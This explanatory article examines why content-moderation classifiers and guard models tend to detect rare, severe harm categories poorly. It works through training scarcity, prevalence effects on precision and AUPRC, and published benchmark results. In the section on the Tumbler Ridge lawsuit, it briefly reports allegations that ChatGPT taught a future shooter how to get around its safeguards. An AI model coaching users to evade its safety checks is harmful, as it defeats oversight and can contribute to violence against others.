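# Why the rarest and most severe harm categories are detected worst

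## How harm classifiers work and how their errors are counted

A harm classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a text or image is to belong to a forbidden category, such as violent threats or the promotion of self-harm. Social media companies run harm classifiers on users' posts. AI companies use them with chatbots, where they are usually called guard models. Most guard models are themselves language models. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 such systems, separates input moderation, which looks for harmful requests, from output moderation, which looks for harmful answers.

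The evidence is mixed on whether classifiers detect the rarest and most severe harms worst. The idea arose because classifiers rarely do equally well on every category, and some of the low scores are in categories where a single miss could lead to a death. Interpreting the evidence requires knowing what the scores count.

### From a message to a decision

OpenAI's moderation service is a useful example because the company has published how it works. A developer sends it a message, such as "I know where you park, and I'll be waiting," and a neural network returns one number for each harm category. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that used a small GPT model whose last layer the engineers had replaced with eight separate outputs, one per category. A message can therefore score high on several categories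 at once, or on none. The current service returns thirteen scores between 0 and 1, according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*. A higher score means more confidence that the category applies.

The system then flags an item if its score is above a decision threshold, which can differ for each category. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film is flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. The system also flags the frame as a whole.

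Developers decide what to do with a flagged item. They can block it, send it to a human reviewer or take action against the account. OpenAI advises against blocking automatically, partly because a chatbot's refusal can itself trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing the user asked for. Developers can also ignore the ready-made flags and set their own thresholds on the scores, such as a very low one for sexual content involving minors. They may have to adjust those thresholds when OpenAI upgrades the underlying model.

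The choice of cut-off can matter as much as the choice of model. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 English prompts. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen Guard, labels each prompt safe, controversial or unsafe. It caught 84% of the harmful prompts and ranked first when "controversial" was counted as unsafe. It caught only 47% and would have ranked tenth when "controversial" was counted as safe. Counting "controversial" as unsafe also raised more false alarms, and the share of alarms that were correct fell from 89% to 69%.

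### How a list of harm categories is built

OpenAI's thirteen categories form six families: harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Each family has a broad parent category and one or two narrower ones inside it. "Hate" covers content that expresses, incites or promotes hatred on grounds such as race, religion or disability, and "hate/threatening" covers hateful content that also includes violence or serious harm towards the group. A slur should score high only on "hate", while a call to burn down a mosque should score high on both. "Sexual" covers material meant to arouse, and "sexual/minors" covers sexual content that includes anyone under 18.

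Markov and colleagues gave two reasons for this nesting. First, a call to kill everyone in a group can have very different repercussions from a claim that its members are dishonest, and most earlier datasets could not record the difference. Second, finer categories reduced disagreement among the people labelling the training data. In their original scheme, level 0 sexual content was harmless material such as sex education, level 1 was legal erotica, level 2 was acts that would be illegal in real life, and level 3 was content involving minors. The model was trained to predict only the broad categories and the three most severe levels: sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and extremely graphic violence.

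Some narrower categories, though, mark a different situation rather than a more severe one. "Self-harm/intent" covers messages in which the writer talks about hurting themselves, which call for a different response than content that promotes self-harm.

Other developers categorize harms differently. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) compared 17 lists with a total of 174 categories. Microsoft's Azure service and Google's ShieldGemma have four categories each, Meta's Llama Guard has 14, and KORA, a child-safety benchmark, has 26. Llama Guard has a separate category for indiscriminate weapons, while the closest one on OpenAI's list is "illicit/violent", which covers advice on illegal acts that mentions violence or getting a weapon. Azure includes child grooming under sexual content. Egal and Taskin found no category on any list for a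 child who tells a chatbot that somebody is hurting them. A score for "child safety" or "weapons" on one system is therefore hard to apply to another, and nobody can compute a score for a harm that the list leaves out.

OpenAI's classifier checks for four of its more serious categories (sexual content involving minors, threatening hate, threatening harassment and violent illicit advice) only in text. If a developer submits an image alone, the service returns a score of zero for these categories whatever the image shows. In a table of results, that zero would look like a failure to recognise the content, even though the classifier never checked the image for that category.

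Severity varies within a single category too. *BingoGuard* (2025) divides self-harm into four levels. The lowest includes medical terms that are harmless in general use, and the highest includes detailed instructions for suicide. A single score for "self-harm" combines these levels, so a classifier could score respectably even if most of the items it missed were at the highest level.

### Severe is one thing, rare is another

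Severity here means how bad the consequences are if the classifier misses one item. For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 52 people, 40 of them experts, mostly in content moderation, and asked each to sort 20 kinds of content from most to least severe. Most participants thought physical harm had the greatest potential to be severe. They also judged a harm worse when it affected more people, when it called for an urgent response, and when its targets were vulnerable. Most ranked the abuse of individual children above coordinated attacks on many adults, which suggests that vulnerability could outweigh the number of people affected.

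Those interviews were about social media. For the dangers of advanced AI, companies have written definitions with numerical thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company also considers whether the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy before it tracks a capability most closely. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A threat against one person meets neither threshold. People who refer to "the most severe categories" may mean a death threat or a recipe for nerve gas, and findings about one may not apply to the other.

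A category's rarity is measured by its prevalence, the share of all items that belong to it. Prevalence depends on a service's traffic as much as on the harm, so a category can be rare on one service and common on another. Participants in the study by Scheuerman and colleagues ranked child exploitation and terrorist coordination as more severe than spam, although spam is far more common, and the researchers concluded that prevalence had not affected the rankings.

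Within a family of harm categories, severity and rarity go together because the more severe category is part of the broader one. Every threatening hateful message is also a hateful message, so threatening hate can't be more common than hate. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, Markov and colleagues found hate in 0.17% of messages and threatening hate in 0.03%. Across families, severity and rarity don't always go together. Sexual content involving minors made up 0.24% of the same sample, more than all hate and more than self-harm, at 0.09%. The sample seems to have been about 6,000 messages, which would mean roughly 14 messages with sexual content involving minors, ten with hate and two with threatening hate. With counts this small, the order could easily change in another sample, but nothing in this one suggests that the most severe category is always the rarest.

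### Counting the errors in one category

Suppose a service handles 100,000 messages and 100 of them contain a threat. That is a prevalence of 0.1%, close to the figure for self-harm in OpenAI's sample. A classifier with a fixed threshold might produce these (invented) counts:

| | Threat | No threat | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 70 | 200 | 270 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 99,700 | 99,730 |
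| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Suppose a classifier checks 100,000 messages, 100 of which contain real threats, and flags 70 of the threats along with 200 other messages. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of real threats that it flags, which is 70 out of 100, or 70%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, which is 70 out of 270, or about 26%. The false positive rate is the share of messages without a threat that it flags, which is 200 out of 99,900, or about 0.2%. The same 200 mistakes affect both precision and the false positive rate, but precision is measured against 270 flags and the false positive rate against 99,900 messages. A classifier can therefore wrongly flag only one harmless message in 500 and still be wrong in about three out of four of its flags.

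Accuracy is the share of all messages that the classifier gets right, here 99,770 out of 100,000, or 99.77%. A program that never flags anything would miss all 100 threats but get the other 99,900 messages right, so its accuracy would be higher, at 99.9%.

Markov and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked their labellers' work. Labellers and auditors could agree almost perfectly because nearly all the messages were harmless. The team switched to checking ten messages per category that the labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the model had scored above 50%, and calculated precision and recall from those.

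Real systems trade off recall and precision differently, and the one with the highest precision can have the lowest recall. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares three classifiers on AI-made images that people had labelled. On self-harm images, OpenAI's classifier had a precision of 93.3% and a recall of 14.9%, so its alarms were nearly always right, but it missed about six images in seven. Amazon's Rekognition caught 64.9% and ShieldGemma 58.5%, but more than four in five of their alarms were false.

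All these figures are for a single threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier catch more threats but also raise more false alarms. Two scores, AUROC and AUPRC, summarize performance across all thresholds. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen message without one, so random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. Random scoring gives an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which is 0.001 in the example.

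AUROC and AUPRC can give very different impressions of the same classifier. If the classifier in the table produced only a yes-or-no flag, its AUROC would be 0.85 (counting ties as half) and its AUPRC about 0.18. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how rare threats are, so a low AUPRC on a rare category does not by itself show poor recognition. A low AUROC can also result from testing a classifier on input it does not support. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* reports an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance, for OpenAI's classifier on hateful images. OpenAI's hate categories do not accept images, so the paper used the highest score from any category instead.

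Most published comparisons then merge the categories into one number. Suppose the same service also receives 5,000 insults and the classifier catches 4,500 of them, a recall of 90%. A pooled average (or micro-average) counts all the harmful items together, which gives 4,570 out of 5,100, or 89.6%. A macro-average is the mean of the two recalls, 70% for threats and 90% for insults, which is 80%. The threats barely affect the pooled figure because there are so few of them.

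Evaluations also differ in what they count as a detection. The benchmark by Harsh and colleagues counts a threat as detected if the guard model calls the prompt unsafe for any reason, while OpenAI scores each category separately. If a classifier recognises a threat against an ethnic group as hate but gives it a low score for threatening hate, the benchmark counts the threat as detected, but OpenAI's figure for threatening hate goes down.

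### The question

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists an AUPRC for each category on text, from tests in 2024, and every narrower category scores below its parent. Threatening hate scores 0.711 against 0.790 for hate, sexual content involving minors 0.872 against 0.950 for sexual content, and threatening harassment 0.637 against 0.832 for harassment. These gaps don't prove that graver categories are detected worse, because the narrower categories are also rarer, and rarity alone can lower AUPRC.

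Recall does not have this weakness, but it varies widely even between severe harms. Harsh and colleagues found that recall, averaged over their 14 models, was lowest for threats, at 43%, and highest for suicide and self-harm, at 78%. Some of this gap may be due to the data and not to the kind of harm. People had labelled the self-harm prompts as harmful, whereas the threats came largely from a collection of web text labelled using an automatic toxicity score.

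Harm classifiers may detect rare and severe categories worse than common and mild ones, for several possible reasons. Developers may have too few examples of rare harms to train a classifier on. Low prevalence also lowers precision: when almost every message is harmless, even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections, even if the classifier is good at telling harmful and harmless messages apart. Some severe content may also be hard to recognise, such as a veiled threat that only its target would understand. The opposing view is that classifiers often do best on the most severe categories. The benchmark by Harsh and colleagues provides some support for this view. Violence had the second-highest average recall, at 71%, after self-harm, while profanity, a much milder category, had 51%.

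## The explanation from too few training examples

The simplest explanation is that harm classifiers learn from labelled examples, and there are very few examples of rare harms. If this is right, classifiers detect severe harms badly only because those harms are often rare, and would detect them as well as mild ones if developers had as many examples of them.

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset. In December 2017 Jigsaw, a technology incubator created by Google, released comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, for a competition on the website Kaggle. About 5,000 crowd-workers labelled the comments, according to *Application of Recurrent Neural Networks In Toxic Comment Classification* (Li, 2018). The training set has 159,571 comments and six labels, and a comment can have several labels or none. Only 478 comments, or 0.3%, are labelled as threats.

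### How training treats a class that makes up 0.3% of the data

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to give each of these comments a score between 0 and 1 for "threat". Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce its average loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the right answer, so it is large when the classifier is confidently wrong and near zero when it is confidently right.

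If the untrained classifier gives every comment a score of 0.5, its average loss is 0.693. Each comment then pushes the baseline score towards its label (1 for a threat, 0 for anything else) with a force equal to the gap between score and label. The 478 threats push up with a total force of 239, and the other 159,093 comments push down with a force of about 79,500, so the baseline falls until the forces balance at 0.003, the share of threats in the data. The average loss is then 0.020, a 97% reduction, but the classifier hasn't learned anything that separates threats from other comments.

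The model still has to learn what threats look like, and most of the training signal comes from other comments. The gradient is the adjustment to the weights that reduces the loss fastest. In *CoGate-LSTM*, Mohammad (2025) writes it as a weighted sum. For Jigsaw's threats, that sum would be 0.003 times the average adjustment for threats plus 0.997 times the average adjustment for everything else. He calls this "gradient dilution". Networks also usually train on small batches, and about five in six random batches of 64 comments would contain no threats. The dilution is worst early in training, because ordinary comments each contribute very little once the model scores them close to zero.

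Words in a comment can raise its score above the baseline. But there are 333 other comments for every threat, so the score reaches 0.5 only if the comment's features, taken together, are at least 333 times as common in threats as in other comments. Suppose the word "kill" appears in 40% of threats and 0.5% of other comments (these figures are invented). It is then 80 times as common in threats, yet a comment with no other telling feature would score only 0.19, and the classifier would not flag it at the default threshold of 0.5.

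That score is correct because about 191 threats and 795 other comments would contain the word. A developer who wants to catch those 191 threats can lower the threshold and accept about four false alarms for each one. Low recall at a threshold of 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a classifier has failed to learn what a threat is.

### Results for the six Jigsaw labels

*Detecting Toxic Content Online and the Effect of Training Data* (Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner, 2019) reports precision and recall on each label for three kinds of classifier trained on the Jigsaw comments. The table shows the results for the best one, a convolutional neural network, which detects sequences of neighbouring words that help identify a label. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.

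| Label | Comments | Share of all comments | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic | 15,294 | 9.6% | 90.5% | 86.5% | 88.4% |
| Obscene | 8,449 | 5.3% | 90.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Insult | 7,877 | 4.9% | 85.8% | 83.2% | 84.4% |
| Severe toxic | 1,595 | 1.0% | 74.8% | 57.2% | 62.8% |
| Identity hate | 1,405 | 0.9% | 80.6% | 66.4% | 72.8% |
| Threat | 478 | 0.3% | 83.6% | 60.3% | 69.7% |

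The three labels with more than 7,000 examples all scored much higher than the three with fewer than 1,600. Recall dropped more than precision. When the network labeled a comment a threat, it was right 84% of the time, but it missed 40% of the threats, and the other two classifiers missed 52% and 66%. Classifiers that start with low scores for rare classes and use a threshold of 0.5 should produce roughly this pattern.

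These figures probably overstate how well the classifiers detect threats, because Zhao and colleagues left out the 143,346 ordinary comments, which had no label. The classifiers therefore never had to tell a threat from an ordinary comment, and threats made up 3% of the comments that remained. Juuti, Gröndahl and colleagues (2020), in *A little goes a long way*, kept the ordinary comments in. They used BERT, a language model pretrained on Wikipedia and books, and tested it on another 63,978 comments, including 211 threats. Its precision and recall for threats were both 54%.

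The best evidence for the scarcity view in the work of Zhao and colleagues comes from training the network on random subsets of the comments, from a small fraction up to the full set. Scores for the three common labels began to level off at about 80% of the data, or around 7,000 examples for "obscene", while scores for the three rare labels were still rising at the full set. Random subsets keep the proportions of the labels roughly the same, so a more even balance of labels cannot explain the improvement.

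### A poor ratio or too few examples

A class can make up a small share of the data and still have many examples. A company with 10 million labelled messages might have 30,000 threats, the same 0.3% share as in Jigsaw. The baseline score would still settle at 0.003, but the classifier would have plenty of threats to learn from. The developer could deal with the poor ratio without new data by moving the threshold or giving threats more weight in training. With only 25 threats, those adjustments can't supply wordings the classifier has never seen. That requires new examples, which is one reason OpenAI's engineers used their model to select which messages people should label next.

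Juuti and colleagues came close to testing the two problems separately. They cut the Jigsaw training set to a twentieth of its size, leaving 25 threats and 7,955 other comments, so the ratio of other comments to threats hardly changed. They then raised the number of threats to 500 in different ways, including copying each threat 19 times and having GPT-2, an early text-generating model, write new ones from the originals. Both methods improved the ratio to 16 to 1, but only GPT-2 added much new wording. The table shows the share of test threats that each of four classifiers caught.

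| Classifier | 478 threats | 25 threats | 25 threats, copied to make 500 | 25 threats plus 475 written by GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression on characters | 34% | 3% | 16% | 33% |
| Logistic regression on words | 36% | 4% | 3% | 42% |
| Convolutional network | 33% | 8% | 7% | 46% |
| BERT | 54% | 0% | 36% | 62% |

With 25 threats, recall fell sharply for every classifier even though the ratio was almost unchanged. BERT labelled every comment as harmless in all 30 runs. Copying the threats helped BERT a lot and the character-based model somewhat, so the ratio did matter for them, but copying didn't help the other two. Adding new wording from GPT-2 helped all four. However, only 15% of the comments BERT then flagged were threats, and Juuti and colleagues warn that people might not consider all of GPT-2's sentences toxic.

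Some of the collapse was due to the threshold. With 25 threats, the character-based model detected only 3% of the test threats at a threshold of 0.5, but its AUROC was 0.973, close to a perfect 1, so it had learned a good deal from those examples. BERT's AUROC was only 0.816. Copying the examples raised it to 0.898, and adding sentences generated by GPT-2 raised it to 0.964, which suggests that BERT had too little wording to learn from.

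Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *A Study of the Class Imbalance Problem in Abusive Language Detection*, found a larger role for the ratio of toxic to non-toxic comments. They fine-tuned BERT on subsets of Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. With 5,000 comments, about 400 of them toxic, F1 averaged equally over the toxic and non-toxic classes was 76.0%. Quadrupling the data at the same ratio raised it to 79.2%, and doubling the data again added almost nothing. But F1 also reached 79.0% with only 5,000 comments when about 590 of them were toxic. That result varied by about two points between runs, and the test set probably also contained a larger share of toxic comments, which would make a high F1 easier to get. Across their eight datasets, the best rebalancing method improved the average by only 0.6 points, less than one would expect if the ratio were the main obstacle.

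### Why coverage matters more than the count

General research on imbalanced data supports the same conclusion. *Foundations of data imbalance and solutions for a data democracy* describes experiments by Japkowicz and colleagues in which even a huge imbalance did no harm if the concept was easy to learn. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) concludes that a very high imbalance ratio does little damage as long as the classes are well separated and the training set has enough examples of each.

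The number of examples a classifier needs depends on how varied the class is. *Bayes Imbalance Impact Index* (2019) describes "small disjuncts", in which a class consists of several separate clusters and the classifier does worst on the smallest. Threats plausibly have this structure, since "I'll kill you", "enjoy your last week" and "I know which school your daughter goes to" have almost no words in common.

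A rare class can itself contain rare types of wording. A type that accounts for 1% of threats has a 78% chance of being absent from a random sample of 25 threats, but less than a 1% chance of being absent from a sample of 478. A type that accounts for 0.1% of threats still has a 62% chance of being absent from the larger sample. Each further gain in coverage therefore takes many more examples than the last, which may be why the scores for Jigsaw's rare labels were still rising slowly at the end.

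Networks may also learn to recognize a rare class by a narrower set of features. *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data* (2022) found that image classifiers relied on a few very strong features for the rarest classes and on a wider range for common ones. The paper conjectures that common classes have more diverse examples. A text classifier that did the same might react strongly to "kill" and miss a threat that mentions a school but doesn't use that word.

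Gaps in coverage also affect common classes. For *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (2018), van Aken, Risch and colleagues combined several classifiers and read 200 of the toxic Jigsaw comments that the combination missed. They did this for "toxic", the label with the most examples, but not for threats. Half of the missed comments contained no common swear word, and 30% contained rare or unknown words, including slang, misspellings and deliberate disguises. The researchers blamed most of the unsolved problems on a lack of training data with unusual vocabulary. They also disagreed with the original label on 23% of the missed comments, and more examples labelled the same way would not resolve those disagreements.

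### Categories that don't fit the pattern

Scores don't quite follow the number of training examples, even on Jigsaw. "Severe toxic" has more than three times as many examples as "threat" but a lower F1. It differs from "toxic" only in degree, so a classifier has little to distinguish them by. Van Aken and colleagues also tested their classifiers on a Twitter dataset in which 5.8% of tweets were labelled as hate speech. F1 for hate was between 0.49 and 0.54, while F1 for Jigsaw's threats, which are about a nineteenth as common, was between 0.67 and 0.74. The comparison is loose, because the Jigsaw scores used a threshold tuned for each label and the Twitter classifiers had to separate hate from tweets that were merely offensive.

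Comparisons within a single dataset are more convincing than comparisons between datasets. In *ToxBuster*, Yang, Maricar and colleagues (2023) trained a version of BERT on chat from the shooting game Rainbow Six Siege. The dataset had 618 lines labelled as threats, and the model scored an F1 of 26% on them. It scored 56% on scams and advertisements, which had only 456 lines, and 46% on extremism, which had 392. Yang and colleagues attribute the low score for threats to the small number of examples, but that can't be the whole reason when the model did much better on two smaller categories. They attribute the higher scores on those two to distinctive language. Threats shared much of their wording with hate and other offensive messages, and the people labelling the chat often found it hard to choose between these categories.

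An Arabic system from 2026 shows the same thing more clearly. Fetouh, Labib and colleagues (2026), in *REGLAT at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, fine-tuned MARBERT, a BERT model pretrained on standard and dialectal Arabic, to sort prompts into seven categories. They did not reweight or resample the 16,835 training prompts. Hate speech was the smallest category, with 943 training prompts and 135 in the development set on which they measured these scores:

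| Category | Development prompts | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult content | 657 | 0.987 |
| Harm to others | 433 | 0.815 |
| Self-harm | 389 | 0.902 |
| Harassment | 322 | 0.848 |
| Fraud and deception | 252 | 0.896 |
| Bullying | 217 | 0.834 |
| Hate speech | 135 | 0.923 |

The rank correlation between the number of prompts and F1 is only 0.07, compared with 0.77 for the six labels in the Jigsaw table. Harm to others, arguably among the gravest of the seven categories, had the lowest F1 despite having the second-highest number of prompts. Many of its errors involved similar categories. The system labelled 28 prompts about harming others as self-harm and 27 self-harm prompts as harm to others. Both kinds of prompt mention weapons and injuries, but they differ in who would get hurt.

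This result counts against the idea that the smallest category must do worst, but it is weak evidence about extreme scarcity. The largest category was only 4.9 times the size of the smallest, whose 943 examples are about twice the number of threats in Jigsaw. Every prompt also belonged to one of the seven categories, so the system never had to find hate speech among thousands of ordinary messages. Its macro-averaged F1 fell from 0.886 on the development set to 0.735 and 0.754 on the blind tests for the competition's two subtasks, so the scores for individual categories may also be too high.

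*Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) points out that some classes stay harder to classify than others even when all have the same number of examples. Scarcity seems to be a strong explanation when a category has a few dozen or a few hundred examples. With a thousand or more, and a pretrained model, how closely the category resembles other categories appears to matter at least as much.

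### Language models that work from a written policy

Most of these experiments used classifiers that had to learn each category from labelled examples. Even BERT, which is pretrained, needs them because the final layer that turns its representation of a comment into a "threat" score starts with random weights. A modern language model can instead read a description of the category and answer in words. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes such a prompt for the Jigsaw comments. The content it defines as safe includes quotations of other people's threats that don't endorse them, and administrative warnings that express no intent to harm.

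A model used in this way isn't trained on Jigsaw's dataset, so it doesn't have to learn from only 478 threats, and ordinary comments can't dominate the gradient or pull the baseline down to 0.003. Its pretraining text, which includes novels, news reports and court records, also contains far more threats than any labelled dataset. If it still detects threats worse than insults, a shortage of labelled threats is unlikely to be the reason.

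The known mistakes of such models mostly have causes other than too few training examples. *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (2023) examined the errors of an early ChatGPT model on comments by software developers. The model had trouble with sarcasm, passive-aggressive remarks and comments that were toxic only in context. In 46 cases, the human label was wrong. The cause is less clear for the guard models that Harsh and colleagues tested, which did worst on threats. Developers usually fine-tune guard models on labelled prompts, so a shortage of threats in that data could have contributed.

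Scarcity can also be a problem in pretraining text, where some wording is rare. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of fans of romance video games, found that its classifiers still missed toxic comments that were disguised or specific to the fans' culture. A policy that defines a threat can't list slang that people haven't invented yet.

Developers who no longer need labelled threats to train a classifier still need them to choose a threshold and check the results. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) tested its method, which needs no labelled training data, on 1,500 Jigsaw comments. At the dataset's usual rate, four or five of those comments would be threats.

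## The explanation from low prevalence

Low prevalence lowers precision, so a rare category can score worse than a common one even when the classifier has plenty of examples of both and separates both equally well from harmless messages. If this explains most of the pattern, classifiers recognise severe harms well enough, and the problem is how people set thresholds and compare scores.

### How prevalence changes precision

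Take any number of messages. The share that is harmful and flagged is recall × prevalence, because the classifier catches that fraction of the harmful messages. The share that is harmless but flagged is the false positive rate × (1 − prevalence). Precision is the first of these divided by the total:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

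Markov and colleagues found sexual content in 1.49% of a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, and they put threatening hate at 0.017% of sampled prompts. Suppose a classifier checks a million messages and has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% on both categories:

| | Sexual content | Threatening hate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | 1.49% | 0.017% |
| Messages in the category | 14,900 | 170 |
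| Correctly flagged | 13,410 | 153 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,851 | 9,998 |
| Precision | 58% | 1.5% |

The number of false alarms is almost the same in both columns, but sexual content has fewer false alarms than correct flags, while threatening hate has about 65 for every correct flag. To reach 50% precision on threatening hate with the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only 153 messages, a false positive rate of about 0.015%, or one in 6,500 harmless messages.

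The prevalence of threatening hate is uncertain. At the 0.03% found in the random sample, precision would be 2.6%, so most flags would still be wrong.

### How false alarms lead to misses

Low precision causes missed threats only when reviewers cannot check every flag. The classifier in the example flags 153 of the 170 threats, but those are among 10,151 flags in total. If reviewers have time for 1,000 flags and pick at random, they will see about 15 threats.

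They would do better to raise the threshold and read only the highest-scoring messages, but this lowers recall. The drop depends on how much the scores of harmful and harmless messages overlap. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, placed so that one threshold gives 90% recall and 1% false positives. Raising the threshold until only 1,000 messages score above it cuts recall on threatening hate to about 69%. Raising it until half the flags are correct cuts recall to about 42%, catching 72 threats and missing 98.

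For sexual content with the same two curves, precision is already 58%, so a service that wants 50% can lower the threshold and raise recall to about 92%. Requiring at least half the flags to be right in both categories therefore produces a recall of 92% on the common category and 42% on the rare one, although the classifier is equally good at recognising both. Services can set a different rule for each category, for instance by weighing the harm of a missed threat against the harm of a false alarm.

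### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuit

Flagging a harmful message is often only the first of several decisions, and a later one can still go wrong. In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI over its handling of ChatGPT conversations with the person who later carried out a deadly school shooting in Tumbler Ridge (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province alleges that the company flagged the conversations but did not warn the police (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*).

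If the allegation is right, an evaluation of the classifier would count those conversations as successes. The alleged failure concerns a second threshold, which sets how worrying a flagged account must be before the company tells the police.

Low prevalence is a problem at that stage too, because most people who write about violence to a chatbot never attack anyone. Suppose a company flags 100,000 accounts in three months and ten of them belong to future attackers (these numbers are invented). If reviewers correctly pick eight of the ten and wrongly pick 1% of the others, the company would send the police about 1,008 names. To keep the total to 200 and still include the eight, reviewers would have to wrongly pick fewer than one in 500 of the other accounts. A company that can't judge accounts that accurately has to either refer many people by mistake or set a threshold so high that it misses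 some attackers.

OpenAI said on October 30, 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown. Nobody can calculate precision or recall from that figure without knowing how many accounts the company flagged or how many referrals turned out to be justified.

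The same announcement describes a milder measure. When a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious about sharing information that the user could misuse. OpenAI can act on weaker evidence here because a mistake means someone gets a less complete answer, whereas a mistaken referral can bring the police to their door.

Thresholds may not have been the only problem in this case. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that ChatGPT taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. When a user learns to word harmful requests more innocently, the requests score lower because the classifier fails to recognize the harm.

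### OpenAI's scores for broad and narrow categories

In June 2026, OpenAI published AUPRCs from September 2024 tests of its omni-moderation classifier. All seven narrower categories score below their parents. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how much rarer than its parent each narrower category would have to be for prevalence alone to produce the gap. The estimate assumes that the classifier separates both categories equally well, that scores follow bell curves of equal width as in the earlier example, and that the parent makes up 10% of the test messages.

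| Narrower category | AUPRC | Parent's AUPRC | Gap | Times rarer than parent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment/threatening | 0.637 | 0.832 | 0.195 | 4.3 |
| Self-harm/instructions | 0.673 | 0.841 | 0.168 | 3.7 |
| Hate/threatening | 0.711 | 0.790 | 0.079 | 1.8 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.872 | 0.950 | 0.078 | 4.0 |
| Violence/graphic | 0.822 | 0.875 | 0.053 | 1.7 |
| Illicit/violent | 0.725 | 0.747 | 0.022 | 1.2 |
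| Self-harm/intent | 0.826 | 0.841 | 0.015 | 1.1 |

None of these ratios is extreme. The gaps for hate and sexual content are almost the same size, but explaining the gap for sexual content requires a much larger difference in prevalence. This is because the classifier ranks so few harmless messages above sexual ones that making the category rarer lowers its score less.

Whether the real ratios are this large depends on the test set. OpenAI's document links to a public test set of 1,680 examples, described in OpenAI's *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022). *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) counts 522 of the examples as harmful. That is 31%, compared with 3.4% in the random sample of OpenAI's traffic. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 98%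 on the test set and 76% on the traffic.

In its description of the set, OpenAI does not say how many examples each category has. It notes that a missing label means the label is unknown, so the number of usable examples can differ between categories. The set has labels for only eight categories, which leaves out five of omni-moderation's thirteen: threatening harassment, both illicit categories, and self-harm intent and instructions. The scores for those five must come from other data or from labels that OpenAI added later.

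For three of the pairs, the traffic sample gives a rough estimate of the test set's proportions. Threatening hate was about a sixth as common as hate in the traffic, sexual content involving minors about a sixth as common as sexual content, and graphic violence about half as common as violence. If the test set had the same proportions, prevalence would more than account for all three gaps. For example, if the classifier separated threatening hate as well as it separates hate, the AUPRC for threatening hate would be about 0.53. The actual figure is 0.711, so the classifier would be recognising threatening hate better than hate in general. This result depends on the assumed proportions, which may be quite different in the public examples because those came from web text and language models.

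Prevalence can't explain how the scores have changed over time. On what appears to be the same public set, the 2022 model of Markov and colleagues scored 0.970 on sexual content and 0.764 on sexual content involving minors, while omni-moderation scores 0.950 and 0.872. If the examples and labels stayed the same, so did the prevalence of both categories, yet the gap shrank from 0.206 to 0.078. The newer model must be better at recognising sexual content involving minors.

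OpenAI's traffic provides a more direct test. Markov and colleagues trained a model on public, synthetic and production data and measured its AUPRC on production messages. It scored 0.851 on threatening hate and 0.843 on hate. Threatening hate can't be more common than hate, so prevalence could only have lowered its score, and the model must have separated it from other messages at least slightly better than it separated hate. Across all eight categories, the rank correlation between prevalence in the random traffic sample and AUPRC is exactly zero. Harassment, the second most common category, scored only 0.453.

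Markov and colleagues describe a validation set of about 5,500 production messages, and a random sample of that size would contain only one or two with threatening hate. This weakens the evidence, because either the set contained a higher share of harmful messages than ordinary traffic does, in which case the true prevalences are unknown, or the score for threatening hate is mostly noise.

### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

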